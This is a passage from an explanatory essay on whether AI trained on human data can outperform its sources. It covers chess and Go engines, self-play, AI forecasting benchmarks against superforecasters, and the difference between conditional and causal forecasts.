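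All three networks finished near 1500, though, which may be the most a network of this size can achieve from a bare list of moves. Training the same network on stronger players' games would help separate the two explanations.

### Mistakes that players share

Maia is a set of nine networks, each trained on 12 million Lichess games between players in one 100-point rating band. The lowest band starts at 1100 and the highest at 1900. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that every version plays above the level it learned from. They compare playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose odd mistakes tend to average out.

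The bots' later Lichess ratings suggest that only the versions trained on weaker players outplayed the people they copied. The 1100 version had a rating of 1459 in blitz, a fast form of chess, and the 1500 version had 1662 in slower games. But the 1900 version had 1611 in blitz, almost 300 points below the people it copied. These ratings may understate the bots' strength, because people can play a bot repeatedly and learn its habits, but probably not by enough to close the top version's gap.

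One reason may be that players' mistakes are only partly random. CSSLab (2020), the Toronto research group behind Maia, points out that if weak players just mixed good moves with random blunders, no program could learn an "1100-rated style". Yet Maia 1100 predicted more than half of 1100-rated players' moves. Even when someone made a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be taken, Maia predicted the exact mistake more than a quarter of the time. In those positions the blunder was the model's most probable move, so a copy at low temperature would play it every time.

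Copies may also fall short because a record of moves leaves out the calculation behind them. A good player looks several moves ahead, while Maia picks its move from the current position without any search. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) tested the effect of adding search to human-trained chess and Go networks, with a penalty for straying from the move probabilities learned from humans. The networks with search won more than 85% of their games against the same networks without it. They also predicted human moves better, presumably because people search too.

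A chess network probably does more with its data than take a vote. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) reports that a network trained only on lists of moves estimates how strong the players are. A simple formula applied to the network's internal activity recovered White's rating with an average error of 150 points. Because most of the games involved players rated between 1550 and 1900, this is less impressive than it sounds. Still, a network that can tell strong players from weak ones doesn't have to average their moves.

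A model trained on human games might even extrapolate beyond them. Zhang and colleagues mention Decision Transformer, which learned from records of attempts at a task, each labelled with how well it went. When users asked for a better result than any in the data, the model sometimes achieved one. This resembles, on a smaller scale, Sutskever's idea that a network could work out what a person wiser than any real one would do, though here the results could be checked against a score.

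### Three ways to beat one's sources

The proof that a perfect copy is only average assumes that every expert is equally likely to have supplied the data on any question. Abreu and colleagues dropped this assumption and identified three ways a model can outperform its sources. These correspond to the first three of Cunningham's five mechanisms. Their artificial world had about 25,000 fictional entities and 54,500 facts.

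| Mode | What the training data must be like |
|---|---|
| Denoising | Experts answer the same questions and make different mistakes |
| Selection | Experts write more about what they know than about what they get wrong |
| Generalization | Different experts know the parts of an answer that none of them knows whole, and the data contain enough examples of combining parts |

Selection, unlike voting, can correct an error that most people share. The first section gave the condition for this as an inequality, which has a short proof. On any question, a copy of experts $a$ and $b$ has an expected score of $g_a r_a + g_b r_b$, where $g$ is each expert's share of the writing on that question and $r$ is the quality of their answers. Since the shares add up to 1, beating $a$ overall requires $E[g_b(r_b - r_a)] > 0$, and beating $b$ requires $E[g_a(r_a - r_b)] > 0$. Adding the two gives $E[(r_a -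 r_b)(g_a - g_b)] > 0$.

Abreu and colleagues varied how strictly the experts kept to their subjects. At the strictest setting, an expert never wrote about topics on which she was always wrong, while at the loosest she wrote down a fifth of the facts on those topics, all incorrectly. The model's accuracy rose steadily with strictness. A model would have no such advantage on a subject where misinformed people write more than informed people, as surely happens on parts of the internet.

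Generalization is the most interesting mode and the least reliable. A typical question asked which award a film's screenwriter had received, where one expert knew who the screenwriter was and another knew the award. A network can memorise the answer to every such question, or it can store single facts and learn a rule for chaining them. Abreu and colleagues argue that a network with a bias towards simple solutions will learn the rule once the two-step examples in its training data outnumber the single facts by more than the complexity of the rule. Their data contained 80,000 two-step examples, so unless the rule is complex, the network should have learned it, but it got about two thirds of the new questions wrong. Rewording the single facts in several ways raised accuracy by only three points, to 37%.

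The network did much better when it named the screenwriter first. Each step is then a question that some expert could have answered, so selection is enough.

### From human games to self-play

Zhang and colleagues say that the effect they describe only removes errors. They offer no evidence that it leads to solutions a human expert couldn't devise. The best-known examples of such solutions come from Go, in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory.

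AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, first learned by imitating human players. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe training a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it predicted 57.0% of expert moves in unseen positions. They then had a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself, and adjusted it to make moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. This method, called self-play, is a form of outcome training that needs no further human games. The adjusted network won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program at the time. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

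The full AlphaGo added a search through possible continuations and a second network that estimated the chance of winning. It beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. The search worked better when the human-trained network supplied the moves to explore than when the self-play network did, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suspect this is because people consider a wider range of promising moves, while self-play had trained the other network to concentrate on one.

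The next program, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes its training, which starts from a network with random settings. For each move, the program uses the network to guide a search of 1,600 continuations, and usually finds a better move than the network alone would have chosen. After the game, an algorithm adjusts the network so that its move probabilities are closer to the search results and its forecast of the winner is closer to the actual outcome. The improved network then guides a better search. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

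A side experiment gives the most useful result on whether there is a ceiling. The researchers trained a network of the same design on human games, mostly between amateurs, then tested it and the self-play networks on games between professionals.

| Network | Professional moves predicted | Brier score for predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
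| Self-play, larger network, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

In Go, the network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves best, but the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours of training. The pattern is the same in chess. Maia, which was trained on human games, matches up to 53% of human moves, compared with about 43% for Leela, which learned from self-play, and 38% for Stockfish. Leela and Stockfish are both far stronger than Maia.

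The self-play networks were also better at predicting which professional would win, according to the article's table, although its text states the opposite. This comparison is less fair, because the researchers gave predicting the winner only a hundredth of the usual weight when they trained the network on human games.

Learning from people first does not necessarily limit how strong a program can become. AlphaGo Master started from human games, continued with the same self-play method as AlphaGo Zero, and beat leading professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Zero later beat Master by 89 games to 11, after 40 days of training and 29 million games, but Master also relied on hand-written descriptions of Go positions, so the human games may not be why it lost. Search also made AlphaGo Zero much stronger, raising its rating from 3,055 to 5,185 on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about three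 games in four.

Self-play also produced discoveries that imitation did not. AlphaGo Zero found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to play previously unknown variations instead. It was surprisingly late to learn "ladders", a capturing pattern that people learn as beginners.

However, self-play teaches a program only about the kinds of position its own games reach. KataGo, another superhuman Go program that learned this way, can mishandle a large ring of connected stones. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website on attacks against such programs, shows an opponent letting KataGo complete a ring, then surrounding and capturing those stones. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert, studied the method and beat KataGo with it himself.

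### What board games have that most decisions lack

Silver and colleagues built perfect knowledge of the rules into AlphaGo Zero, so the program can compute exactly what the board will look like after any sequence of moves and score the final position. Even in Go, the scoring rules that people use are ambiguous if a game stops early, so the researchers used a stricter set during training. Proof checkers can check mathematical proofs with similar exactness, but nothing can do the same for a business plan or a course of treatment.

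Board games are also quick and safe to replay. AlphaGo Zero took about 0.4 seconds over each training move, and a bad move could at worst lose a game. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, argued for doing without human knowledge because it can be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. For a baker deciding whether to lease a second shop, evidence from outcomes has all three of these problems, and other bakers' opinions are much easier to get.

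Her results also depend on how customers and competitors respond, which no rulebook specifies. Diplomacy, a board game in which several players form and break alliances, is a little closer to her situation. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* reports that, in a version without conversation, search kept close to a model of human play raised the win rate against the best existing programs by a factor of 1.4. It also predicted people's moves as accurately as imitation alone. The program could still search using exact rules, but it had to learn from human games how people were likely to play.

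## Forecasting world events

Forecasts of world events can be checked against what happens, although the events can't be replayed like a game of Go. A forecast that a government will fall by March proves true or false by then, whatever the experts thought of it. The questions are also about as messy as ordinary decisions.

AI would have to beat superforecasters, people who have made unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. The Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

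Most of the AI forecasters are general language models with extra software around them. They learned from human text and then from several kinds of feedback, so if they beat people, we can't attribute that to imitation alone.

### How ForecastBench keeps score

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the main test that compares models with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, releases new questions every two weeks about events that haven't happened yet. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from public statistics. One example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. Forecasters answer such questions for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years away. The other half are market questions, which come from forecasting websites and from prediction markets, where people bet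 on events.

The human mark dates from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered a set of 200 questions. ForecastBench uses the median of their forecasts on each one. The models of 2026 answer other questions, which may be easier or harder, so comparing raw Brier scores would be unfair. The Institute therefore subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty. For a market question, this is the squared error of the market's own price on the day forecasts are due:

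$$\text{adjusted score} = (f-o)^2 - (m-o)^2$$

Here $f$ is the forecast, $m$ is the market price read as a probability, and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the forecast is 80%, the market price is 70% and the event happens, the score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market. Dominus (2026) worked through the benchmark's code and data in *The Copier Line* and found that the superforecasters average −0.0173 on the 57 market questions settled so far. Dataset questions have no market price, so the Institute estimates their difficulty from how well the models did on them.

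The public leaderboard converts these scores to a Brier Index, on which always answering 50% gets 50 and perfect foresight gets 100. The index also depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is, so it is a poor guide to trends. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reports that the superforecasters led the nearest AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions in April 2026. By August their index had fallen to 75.6, even though their two-year-old forecasts hadn't changed.

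### From a clear gap to a draw

In 2024, the best models did only about as well as the median of ordinary people with little or no forecasting experience. By October 2025, they were well ahead of the public but trailed superforecasters by 0.020 Brier points. In early 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds estimated in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that the gap was 0.017, roughly the amount by which the leading models had improved in the previous year. They extrapolated that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a margin of error from January 2026 to November 2027.

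In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median. The top system, from the British startup Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before.

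"Indistinguishable" is a fairly weak standard, because with so few human answers to compare against, the test could easily miss a real difference. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind also met this standard, with p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. The Institute itself wrote that the results fit parity better than outperformance.

The Institute gives market questions particular weight because they often call for judgement about one-off events, whereas looking up a lot of numbers, which computers do well, helps with dataset questions. Seventeen entries ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions in July. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied in *Not So Fast* that the two types are not clearly distinct. The Institute's own examples of market questions include whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the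 warmest July on record, which can be settled with a sports database and a climate record.

### Fresh humans on Metaculus

Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares bots with people who are forecasting at the same time. In most seasons since 2024, ten of its Pro Forecasters, whom it picks for their track records, have answered about a hundred of the questions that it also gives to bots. How many vehicles will Tesla deliver this quarter? Will OpenAI file for a stock market listing by 15 March? Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions and pools their forecasts, usually by taking the median. It does the same for the Pros. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is then

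$$100 \times \ln\frac{\text{probability the bots gave to what happened}}{\text{probability the Pros gave to what happened}}$$

A score of zero is a tie. The table takes the earlier seasons from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and the latest one from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The third column undoes the logarithm to give the bots' probability for the true outcome as a share of the Pros'.

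| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability relative to the Pros' | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 89% | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 91% | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 84% | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 82% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% | No |

The bots made no visible progress for a year and then closed nearly the whole gap with the Pros. The spring result was nearly a tie. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin.

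Individually, people are still ahead. In spring, nine of the ten best forecasters were Pros, and in summer six were, including the top four. This may be partly because the Pros could read one another's forecasts and comments, so each Pro's forecast already had some of the benefit of pooling. The bots worked separately and gained more when Metaculus combined their forecasts. In spring, the best bot scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding more bots didn't help because the extra ones were worse. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08.

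By the four standards from the first section, the best AI systems forecast better than the typical person and match the averaged answer of ten specialists. They haven't clearly beaten the best single expert.

Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup, and the winner is whoever's forecasts stay closest to the truth for longest over about four months. An AI won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth. People had taken the first two places in the spring Cup, and in July Metaculus users had given a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer one, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander.

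The Cup is a less rigorous test than the contest with the Pros. With only about fifty questions, luck matters a lot. Only two of the ten best humans in spring were also in the top ten partway through the summer. The scoring probably favours entrants who can update their forecasts at any hour. Many entrants also barely take part. A bot running on Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring Cup, but it also came 33rd among the just 54 entrants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions.

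Some AI forecasters have also made money. One developer behind Preseen, a forecasting startup, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Alexander suggests three reasons why bots that are no better than top humans could do this. First, the best human forecasters probably beat the markets too. Second, AI may have a special advantage in finance. Third, bots are faster and more diligent. Plenty of people can beat prediction markets, but they need hours to find each mispriced bet, while a program can bet on hundreds of markets a week.

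### What a scaffold adds

A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, search, steps to follow or several copies of itself. Metaculus runs a very simple one as a baseline. It searches the news, gives the model a prompt of about 30 lines, collects five forecasts and combines them. The prompt uses advice that people developed for human forecasters. Before answering, the model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters lean towards the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.

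Cassi's system does more, as Bastani and colleagues explain:

1. It breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries for them.
2. It retrieves documents and discards those that are stale or irrelevant.
3. Several models each make a forecast.
4. Another model reads their reasoning and settles on a final number.
5. If that number is far from the market price, a model reviews it and may change it.

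The last step alone improved Cassi's score by nearly 0.01 Brier points. xAI's entry tied with Cassi's at that stage, although xAI only gave its model standard tools, such as web search, and averaged eight forecasts.

Alexander asked a commercial system from the startup FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system used three subagents, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7% after five minutes, at a cost of $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said between 5% and 10%. Nobody will know the outcome for 14 years, but both systems' forecasts fell within the human's range, and human superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 and take a week.

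Some scaffolds also correct the final number. In Platt scaling, a developer takes a model's past forecasts $p$ and their outcomes, and finds the two numbers $a$ and $b$ that would have made the forecasts most accurate:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 1.5, a forecast of 80% becomes 89%. A $b$ above 1 corrects for underconfidence, and a $b$ below 1 for overconfidence. This method is outcome training with two adjustable numbers. When Metaculus applied it to bots' forecasts from early 2025, their Brier score on yes-or-no questions fell by 0.016, about as much as the leading models improved in a year on ForecastBench, which uses different questions. Cassi skips this step because it finds that current models are already well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

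In autumn 2025, the five best scaffolded bots beat a simple baseline bot by 5 to 11 points a question on Metaculus's scale. New models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimated that a good scaffold was equivalent to around nine months of model progress. The baseline bot's rank fell from second of 96 bots in spring 2025 to 18th of 173 a year later.

It's less clear which parts of a scaffold matter. Most of the evidence comes from surveys of what bot makers did, which don't show why the winners won. Jeffrey Liang, working alone, spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the bot that won the summer Cup. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

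### Doubts about the draw

Good Judgment mainly objects that ForecastBench compares improving AI models with forecasts people made in 2024. Those superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their answers. In practice, they discuss questions in teams, which do better than individuals in randomised trials. The Institute concedes that its statistical method for comparing newer models with the 2024 forecasters becomes less reliable with time. It planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

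This objection to ForecastBench is fair, but the Metaculus results largely answer it. The Pros there make current forecasts and can talk to each other, and the bots have still matched them. When Good Judgment wrote its reply in July, the Pros had won every Metaculus contest reported by then by a wide margin. Metaculus published the spring result in September.

The comparison may also be biased against the models. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that it compares a single model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than the crowd's individual members. That was a good objection for bare models in 2025, but it is weaker for Cassi, which is itself a small crowd.

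The models may also be copying market prices. ForecastBench's prompts for market questions can include the market price from ten days before the deadline, and forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. Dominus compared the Institute's own baseline models with and without the price. They scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without it, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by repeating the price.

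Dominus also tested 527 entries against the market, and 442 were significantly worse. After a correction for the number of tests, none was significantly better. The comparison is a little harsh on the entries because it uses the market price on the day of the deadline, which is more recent than the price in the prompt. But 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than simply copying the older price.

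The superforecasters also had the market prices, and their written reasoning refers to them, so Cassi's access to the prices doesn't bias the comparison. Both did slightly better than the market, Cassi by 0.0220 Brier points and the superforecasters by 0.0173. But a draw on market questions means only that both made similarly small improvements on the market price, which is already something like the average of many people's answers.

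Developers can submit several versions of a system and the luckiest one rises, which makes the top of the leaderboard look better than it is. Of the 527 entries, 90 could plausibly be as good as the market, and Dominus calculated that about two of those would look significantly better than the market by chance alone. Two did, Cassi and the superforecasters. Dominus argues that both should still be taken seriously because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. This argument works for the superforecasters, but the Institute singled out Cassi because it was already at the top of the same leaderboard, so its selection is hardly independent evidence.

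The last doubt is about leakage, which occurs when a model has already seen the answer. Many claims that AI matches superforecasters rest on backtests, in which a model "predicts" events that have already happened. Its training data may contain the outcome, or a search engine may return an article published after the event. Metaculus notes in its review of this research that telling a model to pretend it doesn't know the outcome doesn't fix this. One widely discussed paper reported a Brier score of 0.0934 for its model and 0.0952 for a human crowd on 177 old questions, but it had applied Platt scaling only to the model's forecasts, and the result didn't hold up on other questions. ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments avoid leakage by collecting forecasts before anyone knows the answers.

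Good Judgment prefers a backtest by the Financial Times, which compared an AI, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions and took precautions against leakage. The AI only matched the market, and its written reasoning leaned heavily on market trackers. The superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 cut, they put its probability at 100%, while the market's figure was in the low 90s. But a forecast of 100% that comes true beats one of 92% by only 0.0064 Brier points, and the Fed's rate decisions are few and cover a narrow subject.

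### Is the ceiling in the world?

If people and machines now forecast equally well, the reason may be that neither can do much better. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that in some fields most of the remaining error is irreducible because the events themselves are partly random, and that people are already close to the limit. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly teams of humans with simple automated tools, though they were unsure how much to allow for minor human failings such as poor calibration.

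*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says events have falsified their forecasting prediction or soon will. That is premature, because a draw is what they predicted. The prediction is also getting harder to test, since leading human forecasters now use AI for research, and it isn't obvious that a language model still counts as a simple tool.

Some algebra helps to separate the kinds of limit. Suppose that everything anyone could find out today puts the probability of an event at $p$, while the evidence a forecaster actually has supports $q$. She says $f$. Averaged over many questions, her Brier score is

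$$E[(f-o)^2] = E[(f-q)^2] + E[(q-p)^2] + E[p(1-p)]$$

The cross terms vanish because nobody can predict from the old evidence which way new evidence will shift the probability. The first term is the error from handling evidence badly, the second is the error from missing some evidence, and the third is irreducible uncertainty.

Suppose national polls give challengers a 60% chance in a group of local elections. Someone who also read the local newspapers would know that the chance is 80% in half of the districts and 40% in the other half. A forecaster who reads only the polls, and slightly overestimates the challengers, says 70% everywhere. Her expected Brier score is 0.25, of which 0.01 comes from her overestimate, 0.04 from not reading the newspapers and 0.20 from chance. She would score the same by forecasting 50% for every race, even though four fifths of her error comes from chance and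 she couldn't have avoided it.

The third term includes any limit set by the world, which applies to every forecaster. If models learned from people to misread evidence in the same ways, that limit would show up in the first term. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect claim that the first two terms are already small for trained people.

Daniel Reeves, a researcher on prediction markets, makes a similar case from data. In a 2010 study, he and his colleagues found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports results and 6% on box-office takings. If a crowd with money at stake can barely improve on a formula, perhaps hardly anything is left to predict. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sport is an unusual case, because leagues use drafts and salary caps to keep teams equal and results uncertain. The market's gain over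 the formula was also half as large as the formula's own gain from using the teams' records, which makes 3% seem less trivial. World events are also more predictable than sports results. In Reeves's sports data, the markets were only 0.04 Brier points better than always guessing 50%, while Metaculus's Pros are 0.13 better on their questions.

Alexander then tried to estimate how much room for improvement is left, using a scale based on Metaculus scores. He acknowledges that several of the figures are rough guesses.

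| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% on every question | −20 |
| Average person | 0 |
| Best model without a special scaffold | 20 |
| Crowd of Metaculus users | 25 |
| Best AI forecaster, mid-2026 | 30 |
| Professional superforecasters | 35 |
| Best human team in ideal conditions | 40–50 |
| AI limit, if its gain over people equals the markets' gain over formulas | 56 |
| AI limit, if its gain over the best team equals that team's gain over earlier superforecasters | 65 |
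| Perfect foresight | 100 |

The limit of 56 is the more interesting one because it uses Reeves's own small percentages and still puts AI 21 points above the professionals, more than half the distance from an average person to a professional. But both limits are analogies. One improvement in method may not be as large as another, and the 65 relies on the best team's own generous account of its record. Alexander put the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI will go far beyond the best humans instead of levelling off near them.

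The Pros and the bots gave different probabilities, so at least one team was making avoidable errors. If both had reached the limit set by the world, their probabilities would have matched. The margin of error on the spring result implies that their scores typically differed by about 18 points on a question, which means that one team gave the true outcome roughly a fifth more probability than the other. Aitchison and colleagues found that a mixture of models can beat the best model in it, which also suggests avoidable error, because averaging can't remove irreducible uncertainty. We can't tell from either result how much avoidable error remains, and it may not be a lot.

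Machines have an obvious advantage in the second term, the evidence a forecaster misses. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, wrote in his newsletter Telling the Future (2026) that Preseen's system had read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. He wrote that a model can do a week of his research in half an hour. He still thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than people's, but he now believes judgement matters less than he used to think, because people often use it to replace analysis they have no time for. If he is right, AI could forecast better than the best humans without having better judgement in the usual sense.

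The clearest candidate for an error that models share with people is underestimating AI progress. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, Alexander writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions, but that both have made this error every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it did. Forecasters are usually advised to start from how often something has happened before and adjust only a little. That advice seems to fail here, and the models follow it as faithfully as people do. Some experts told Alexander that the repeated misses may need no explanation, because advances in AI tend to come together and several misses may therefore count as only one.

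Training on outcomes could in principle correct such habits, but it is poorly suited to forecasting. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes three difficulties. Outcomes are noisy, so a good forecast often scores worse than a bad one, and similar events are too rare for the luck to average out. A model already knows how most past events turned out, so it can't practise on them. And on a yes-or-no question, a model can often earn its reward by guessing. By contrast, AlphaGo Zero had millions of games to learn from, all with a clear winner. Even so, Metaculus reports that Mantic, another British startup, trained an open model on past questions until it matched Google's much stronger Gemini 3 Pro, though only in a backtest.

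Nearly all of this evidence concerns forecasts for the next few months. ForecastBench includes questions about dates up to ten years away, but the first ten-year answers won't be known until 2034. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks people still have an edge over periods of years, but nobody has been able to check this. Some subjects may also become unpredictable sooner than others. Weather forecasts become no better than chance about 15 days ahead, because small atmospheric disturbances grow until they overwhelm everything else. No one knows whether elections and wars have a similar limit.

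## Forecasting the consequences of a decision

Most tournament questions are about what will happen. Someone making a decision needs to know what her choice would cause, and an excellent forecaster may not be much help with that. Suppose the baker finds that other bakeries lost hardly any customers when they raised the price of bread by a tenth. Most of them did it when flour had become more expensive for everyone, so their competitors raised prices too. If she alone raises hers this week, her regular customers can buy their bread from a competitor nearby.

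The other bakeries' records support a conditional forecast, which is the probability of one event given that we observe another. But she needs a causal forecast, which is the probability of one event if someone chooses to cause another.

### When a decision is a symptom

FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* has an example with higher stakes, in which the author played a senior policymaker deciding whether to back a pause in training the most advanced AI systems. He asked Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, for the chance that an event caused mainly by AI would do more than $1 billion of damage. The model's estimate was 62% if the United States legislated a pause before the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't.

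The model gave a pause only a 1.5% chance of passing and argued that a government so opposed to one would change course within weeks only after a shock. A shock would also make heavy damage likely, so the 62% describes a world in which something has already gone badly wrong. It is a reasonable answer to the question as asked. Most people would conclude from the 62% that a pause makes a disaster about eight times as likely, but the model's written reasoning doesn't support that.

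Let $A$ be the pause, $B$ the disaster, and $s$ whether a shock has occurred. Then

$$P(B|A) = \sum_s P(B|A,s)\,P(s|A) \qquad\qquad P(B|\mathrm{do}(A)) = \sum_s P(B|A,s)\,P(s)$$

where $\mathrm{do}(A)$ means that someone brings $A$ about. The conditional forecast on the left uses the chance of a shock among worlds that have a pause. The causal forecast on the right uses the chance of a shock in general, because choosing a pause doesn't make a shock any likelier to have happened.

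Some made-up numbers reproduce the model's forecasts. Suppose a shock has a 2% chance of happening and leads to a pause 70% of the time, while the chance of a pause without a shock is 0.1%. Suppose also that a pause always lowers the risk of disaster slightly, from 70% to 66% after a shock and from 8% to 5% otherwise.

| | Chance of a shock | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| We learn that a pause has passed | 93% | 62% |
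| We learn that no pause has passed | 0.6% | 8% |
| We bring about a pause | 2% | 6% |
| We prevent a pause | 2% | 9% |

With these numbers a pause cuts the risk by a third, yet the conditional forecasts make it look like a catastrophe.

The causal formula is right only if $s$ covers everything that influences both the decision and the outcome. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, reports that experts at the Forecasting Research Institute suggest giving an AI many such variables and having it forecast every combination. Ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 combinations, which would be absurd to ask of a person but is easy for a model. At least one company does something like this, but nobody has studied how well it works. Omitting a variable that influences both the decision and the outcome would still distort the answer.

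FutureSearch takes a more informal approach. It restricts its "decision forecasts" to cases that meet four conditions:

1. A specific person is deciding. With a committee, the forecaster starts thinking about what would have made the members agree.
2. That person supplies the context, such as a grant application.
3. The decision is soon, so the forecaster needn't guess how the world will change before it.
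4. The decision is hard to reverse. Otherwise "no" this month may only mean "yes" next month.

The software then prompts its forecasting model to predict as if it were in the room with the decision maker and to treat each option as a separate hypothetical. Other people may react to the choice, so its effect can depend on details the user has to specify. For instance, a donation has no single effect until she says whether it is public or anonymous, because a public grant can signal to other donors that they should give too, and an anonymous one can't.

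The conditions are sensible, and the second probably matters most. A grantmaker may fund a project because she has met the applicant and was impressed. A forecaster that doesn't know this could take the grant as a sign that the project will do well, and so attribute to the money results that would come from the applicant's talent. But FutureSearch sells this product, and the track record it cites is for ordinary forecasts. It judges its causal forecasts to be as good as a great human adviser's because their reasoning reads well. It also says it has not fixed the training-pause example, where a legislature makes the decision and could later reverse it.

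### Conditional questions so far

Researchers can at least score conditional forecasts by waiting for the condition to come true and ignoring the questions where it doesn't. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this about a year before Alexander wrote in November 2026. The models of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't quite interpret the conditional form correctly.

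The Institute's experts told Alexander that they expect models to get better at conditionals gradually, with no sudden jump. They wouldn't guess whether current models are better or worse than an average smart person, but thought the models still trail top superforecasters. The Institute is preparing a benchmark to test this opinion. But the experts had reported parity on ordinary questions four months earlier, so they aren't reluctant to credit AI.

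### Replaying the world

We cannot score a causal forecast just by waiting, because the real world follows only one course, but we can run a computer game several ways from the same point. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) presents a benchmark built on Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade, research technologies and fight. The researchers save a game, change one thing in a copy, and let the computer play on. They then score forecasts about the altered world against what happened in it.

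In a pilot, Lee and colleagues switched one civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. Telling nine models about the change brought their forecasts closer to the altered world's outcome, by 0.013 to 0.062 on average. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score was 0.169 without any condition and 0.165 with an empty one, but it worsened to 0.360 when the prompt described the change to a republic. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was responding to the change itself and not just to the word "if". But its forecasts after being told of the change were worse than answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25.

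A larger study, by Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran eleven models on 475 Freeciv worlds. From each saved game the researchers continued an unedited copy, a copy with a real edit, and a copy with a placebo edit that should make practically no difference. They measured how well a model predicted the size of an effect with

$$1 - \frac{\sum|\hat d - d|}{\sum|d|}$$

where $d$ is the real effect and $\hat d$ the predicted one. Perfect predictions score 1, and always predicting no effect scores 0. Suppose one edit adds two cities and another removes two, and a model predicts a gain of five and a loss of four. It has both directions right, but its errors add up to 5 and the real effects to 4, so it scores −0.25.

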